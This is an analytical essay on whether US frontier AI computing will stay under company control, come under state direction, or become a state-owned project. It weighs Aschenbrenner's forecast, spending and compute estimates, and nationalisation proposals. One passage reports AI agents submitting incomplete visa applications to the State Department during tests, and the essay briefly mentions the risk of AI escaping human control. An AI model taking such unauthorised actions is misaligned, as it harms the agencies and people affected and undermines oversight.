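- Company control: companies own the largest clusters and make most of the decisions about them, with the government as one customer among many.
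- State direction: companies still own the clusters, but the government makes some of the important decisions, such as what security applies or which training runs may start.
- State ownership: the government owns a single national project with the largest cluster of all, and no company has anything to match it.

Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* explains that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each big AI company. The state would then have a large stake, but the companies would still compete and run separate clusters. A government could also use contracts to merge the companies' work into one project without owning any chips.

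### Aschenbrenner's argument for "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It concerns superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than humans. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will exist by about 2030 and will matter more in war than any other weapon. A lead of a few months could be decisive.
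2. Companies can't stop China from stealing it. Only the government can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection that would be necessary.
3. A chief executive should not command such a weapon, and companies racing each other would neglect safety.
4. Officials will see all this once AI frightens them, and will then act suddenly, as they did over Covid in March 2020.
5. Some form of government project will therefore be running by 2027 or 2028.

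Aschenbrenner thinks the government might form a joint venture with AI developers and cloud companies, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect soldiers to seize data centres. Instead, the developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The state would then direct the project almost as fully as if it owned it.

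The premise about military importance has partly come true, since American forces used Claude in the war with Iran. But the Pentagon also expected to replace it within 180 days, so no single company's model was decisive. AI of the kind Aschenbrenner describes doesn't exist yet. (In September President Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this changed only the name.)

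A technology can matter greatly to the military without becoming a state project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, which private companies mostly supply, and that the government is often not their largest customer. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. But only governments want to buy nuclear bombs, whereas businesses and armies want much the same AI models and can run them on the same clusters.

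One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports state direction better than state ownership. The B-29 bomber was the most expensive American weapons project of the Second World War, costing more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing, a private company, built it for the military and later used what it had learned to build passenger jets.

The premise about theft is plausible but hard to check. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI developers, but the public version is redacted. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives more specific evidence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), using a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. No company had reached level three by September 2024. Level three would probably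 stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state takes level four or five.

Weak security is a good reason for government help, but it isn't enough to justify a single project. The research organisation Forethought notes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. It also warns that one national project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that a very large one would have more people and buildings to protect. Microsoft's isolated system in Iowa shows that a company can own a machine that meets the intelligence agencies' standards for top-secret material.

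Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies would probably help push the government to act. But in 2026 officials reacted mainly to the behaviour of the AI systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports, for instance, that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

His forecast of state intervention has so far been right about who would get involved, but not about what they would do. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the defence secretary and the vice president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But its assignment does not resemble the start of a secret crash programme. The force will coordinate policy and write a report within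 120 days. It will also consult consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

Other recent measures have also been mild. Trump's June order on new models and the September accord are both voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Trump doesn't share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody should slow its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In its biggest clash with an AI developer, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic from its supply chain, whereas a government preparing to merge the developers would have wanted to work more closely with it.

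Aschenbrenner could reply that governments always look inactive until they act. Before the Manhattan Project, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research (about $135,000 today), and for months an American committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible. The full effort started only in December 1941. Government inaction in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against him. This reply will be much less convincing at the end of 2028, when his predicted dates will have passed.

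*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that Aschenbrenner's forecast helps to create the dangerous world it describes. If American officials believe that a race for a decisive weapon is inevitable, they will start one, and China will respond. The effect of one essay is difficult to measure, but *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner's with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI into the mainstream. Five months after his essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China made such a project its top recommendation.

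### Capital, speed, staff and customers

Those who expect companies to stay ahead of governments argue that companies have more money to spend, build faster, employ the best people and have customers who will pay for the next cluster.

The claim about money is easy to test. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the peak spending of two famous state projects as a share of US national income and converts it into 2025 dollars. These figures imply a national income of about $30.5 trillion, which lets us put recent AI spending on the same scale.

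| Spending | Share of US national income | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA, at the peak of the Apollo programme | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| AI data centres, hardware and networking, early 2026 | 1.4% | About $427 billion |
| All capital investment planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | About 2.4% | $720–740 billion |

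The bottom row includes warehouses and foreign sites, so the row above it is the fairer comparison. The figure in that row is still three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak. To match it, Congress would have to appropriate about $420 billion, which is 350 times the $1.2 billion it has just refused the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

The US government could raise the money for the largest clusters. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress appropriated more than 10% of national income within weeks during the pandemic. Belfield accepts that governments borrow heavily for wars and sudden crises, but notes that they have refused to do so for the move to clean energy and expects them to treat AI the same way. Governments have even less reason to borrow because private investors are already paying. The claim that governments won't spend this much therefore holds in normal times,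 but might not hold in a war.

Companies are clearly faster. Berg and Ho say that xAI built the first Colossus in just over four months, and that even 16 months would normally be very impressive. The US government's Frontier supercomputer took about five years, but much of that time was spent waiting for new chips. Korea's government chose companies to install thousands of existing chips within about a month. A government that bought chips already on sale and used priority orders to get them first might not be much slower than a company, though none has tried this with a million chips.

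Companies have a larger advantage in recruiting staff than their salaries suggest. Belfield describes how AI researchers would work under a state-level security regime. Many would need a particular citizenship and no close family in hostile countries. They would have to answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. They would work without their phones in small, windowless and sometimes hot rooms. Much of their current pay is also in company shares, which a takeover could make worthless. A contractor could ease some of these drawbacks, as the national laboratories' operators do. If AI systems end up doing most of the research, as Aschenbrenner expects, the staff will matter less than the machines and models.

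The argument about customers also explains why high costs need not lead to a single project. Suppose that training a leading model costs $100 billion and that such models bring in $250 billion in total. Two companies splitting the market equally would each take in $125 billion and cover their costs, but three would each take in about $83 billion and lose money. Forethought concludes that rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, especially since competition law discourages monopolies.

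Voters also have a stake in the companies' success. AI-related spending made up about 38% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis cited by Futurism, though some economists dispute this. According to Belfield, technology companies account for around a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index. A president who confiscated the leading AI companies would hurt millions of people's pension savings.

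If customers and investors become less enthusiastic, companies could lose their advantages in money and speed at the same time.

### How large a run a state project could support

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Colossus 2 would need more than five years for a run of that size. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, combine the private sector's AI computing and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They were not predicting or recommending such a project.

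One of their two calculations starts from a budget:

- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
- In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Chips improve by 30% a year, so three years of spending buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 first-year budgets.
- Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed, and the run achieves 40% of it.
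- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 2 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

The other calculation adds up the chips that American companies already had and those they were likely to buy. The result is 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. But at 40% of full speed, that many H100s would do slightly less than 2 × 10²⁹, so the headline figure looks more realistic.

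Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which they thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. Their estimate is probably too low, because it allows only about 250 watts for each H100-equivalent, whereas Colossus 2 uses about 845. At that rate the project would need 23 gigawatts for its chips alone. Newer chips are more efficient, but they would have to be more than three times as efficient as those in Colossus 2 to run on 7.4 gigawatts. A shortage of electricity could therefore delay a single huge site for longer than Berg and Ho expected.

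They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one. Since no project had started by the end of 2026, a state could hardly finish one by the end of 2027.

The four big technology companies alone plan to invest about three times the Apollo-sized budget, so a state project today would add less through its money than through its ability to pool the companies' chips. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

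### One project or several

Putting everything into one project makes sense only if a year's progress is worth the risks. Forethought examines three of these risks in its paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

The most complicated question is how a single national project would affect racing. It would end the race between American companies. It might also extend the US lead over China, giving the Americans time to slow down and make their most dangerous models safe. But China could respond by merging its own efforts, and pausing a project created to beat China would be politically hard. A single project would also end any competition between American companies to look safer than each other.

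Forethought can't tell whether a single AI project would be more secure, because it would be harder to steal from but more people would try. It is more confident that one project would concentrate power, because no rival would have the skill or the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the public would have less access to the best AI. A law could require the project to share its models and submit to checks, but the government could later drop those requirements, whereas competition forces companies to sell good models.

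Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very unsure, and says it might change its mind if securing several companies proved impossible. It also puts the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for more time to make AI safe.

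Belfield adds a third possibility, a US-led partnership with allied countries and the main companies. He ranks the options on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders can't steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | No release before tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
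| Non-adversarial | No race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its owners are unlikely to abuse it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If all seven count equally, the private and national projects' ranks each total 16, and the allied project does much better with 10 (lower is better). Ranks don't show how far apart the options are, so the totals are only a rough guide. Counting security double puts the national project ahead of the private one, with 17 against 19, while counting misuse double puts the private one ahead, with 18 against 19. The choice between these two depends on whether theft or abuse of power seems worse, and much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Forethought is over the same question.

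The allied project's high rankings depend on the allies having real influence. Belfield argues that they would have some, because the United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, and because allies could leave if they objected. But he expects Washington to make the final decisions and notify or consult its partners, which might not do much to deter a president who wanted to misuse the project. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get limited access. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Forethought took up the idea of a project run by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but published the series as unfinished work and doesn't plan to take most of it further.

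### The argument over nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take over the AI companies outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of people nobody should trust. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman says outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors. He argues that the companies are either building something that could kill everyone or deceiving the public, and that either is a good reason to remove their owners.

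Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, since France paid shareholders large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he wrote that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act for the takeover.

His proposal faces legal obstacles, because the act no longer allows seizures and the Constitution requires compensation. He is also alarmed that AI companies are becoming part of the national security state, but nationalisation would give that state direct control of their models, under a president who doesn't want to slow AI down. A supporter could answer that voters can replace a president but not a company's owner, though this holds only if the government couldn't use AI to stay in power.

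The government might also be able to create a single project without taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests using the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic were together using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year at this spring's price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $60 billion, which Congress would have to provide. The act also lets the president control how goods are distributed without buying them. But in civilian markets this power generally covers only scarce materials that the military can't get otherwise, and the companies would certainly sue.

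Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. Under either, he argues, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He thinks competition is a better way to choose, because many companies can try different ideas and the ones that fail are dropped. He would deal with AI's risks through ordinary taxes and rules that apply to everybody.

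Thierer's argument is strongest against a single state project, which would have to commit to one approach. It is less persuasive as a description of the present market, since five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It also does little to rule out state direction, because a law requiring every large cluster to meet the same security standard would be a general rule of the kind he prefers.

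Some of the companies' leaders seem open to the idea. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Elon Musk replied "Good point" when Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted nationalisation if AI companies destroyed office jobs while refusing to work with the military.

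These remarks show that the industry takes the possibility seriously, but they are poor evidence of what will happen. Karp sells software to the military and benefits if other companies feel obliged to cooperate with it. Altman gave no plan for handing OpenAI over. Casey Newton, a technology journalist quoted by Futurism, thinks Altman doesn't want nationalisation now and hopes an agreement with the government will relieve the pressure.

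### Signs to watch

The table lists events that would make one forecast more likely than the others.

| Sign | Forecast it favours | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep setting records for size, under rules they write themselves | Company control | Colossus 2 leads, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be larger by 2028 |
| The law makes incident reports or approval of training runs compulsory | State direction | Clayton's task force is considering compulsory incident reports |
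| The president compels companies to supply computing | State direction, or ownership if he takes nearly all of it | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February but did not |
| Congress pays for a publicly owned cluster of record size | State ownership | A Senate draft gives all the Energy Department's Genesis work at most $467.8 million |
| Spies steal a leading model, or an AI system causes a disaster | State direction or ownership | Claims of Chinese infiltration, and several incidents with AI agents |
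| Investors stop paying for new clusters | State ownership, if the government steps in | Spending is still rising fast, but Argonne is looking for $6 billion |

State direction looks like the most likely outcome for 2030, although there isn't much of it yet. Officials from both parties want some say over the most powerful models, and they can get it without paying for clusters. There is no sign of the money needed for state ownership. Even if all of the Senate's $467.8 million went to chips, it would buy about 5,900 of Nvidia's GB300s.

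A security crisis could change this quickly, but its effect would depend on what went wrong. If spies stole a model from one careless company, Congress could impose security standards. Congress would have more reason to merge the projects if several well-defended companies lost their models one after another, because this would suggest no company could protect them.

A financial crash could lead to state ownership even if none of Aschenbrenner's premises came true. If investors lost faith in AI, some cluster owners might be unable to repay their loans, and the government could buy their clusters cheaply or rescue the owners to protect the banks. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 for similar reasons, and had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Kalash opposes automatic rescues because taxpayers would bear the losses after investors had taken the profits.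 A crash would also make the largest cluster less attractive to own, because customers would probably have stopped paying for what it produced.

The task force's report will be an early test of whether the government will direct the companies or leave them in control. It is due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's deadline for the companies' independent directors to hold their first reviews. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but two Democratic members of the House have questioned whether the task force will produce anything enforceable. If the report recommends a legal duty to report incidents and Congress enacts it, the government will have a firmer basis for directing the companies than voluntary promises. If the report proposes only more promises, company control will look more likely, at least until the next serious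 incident.
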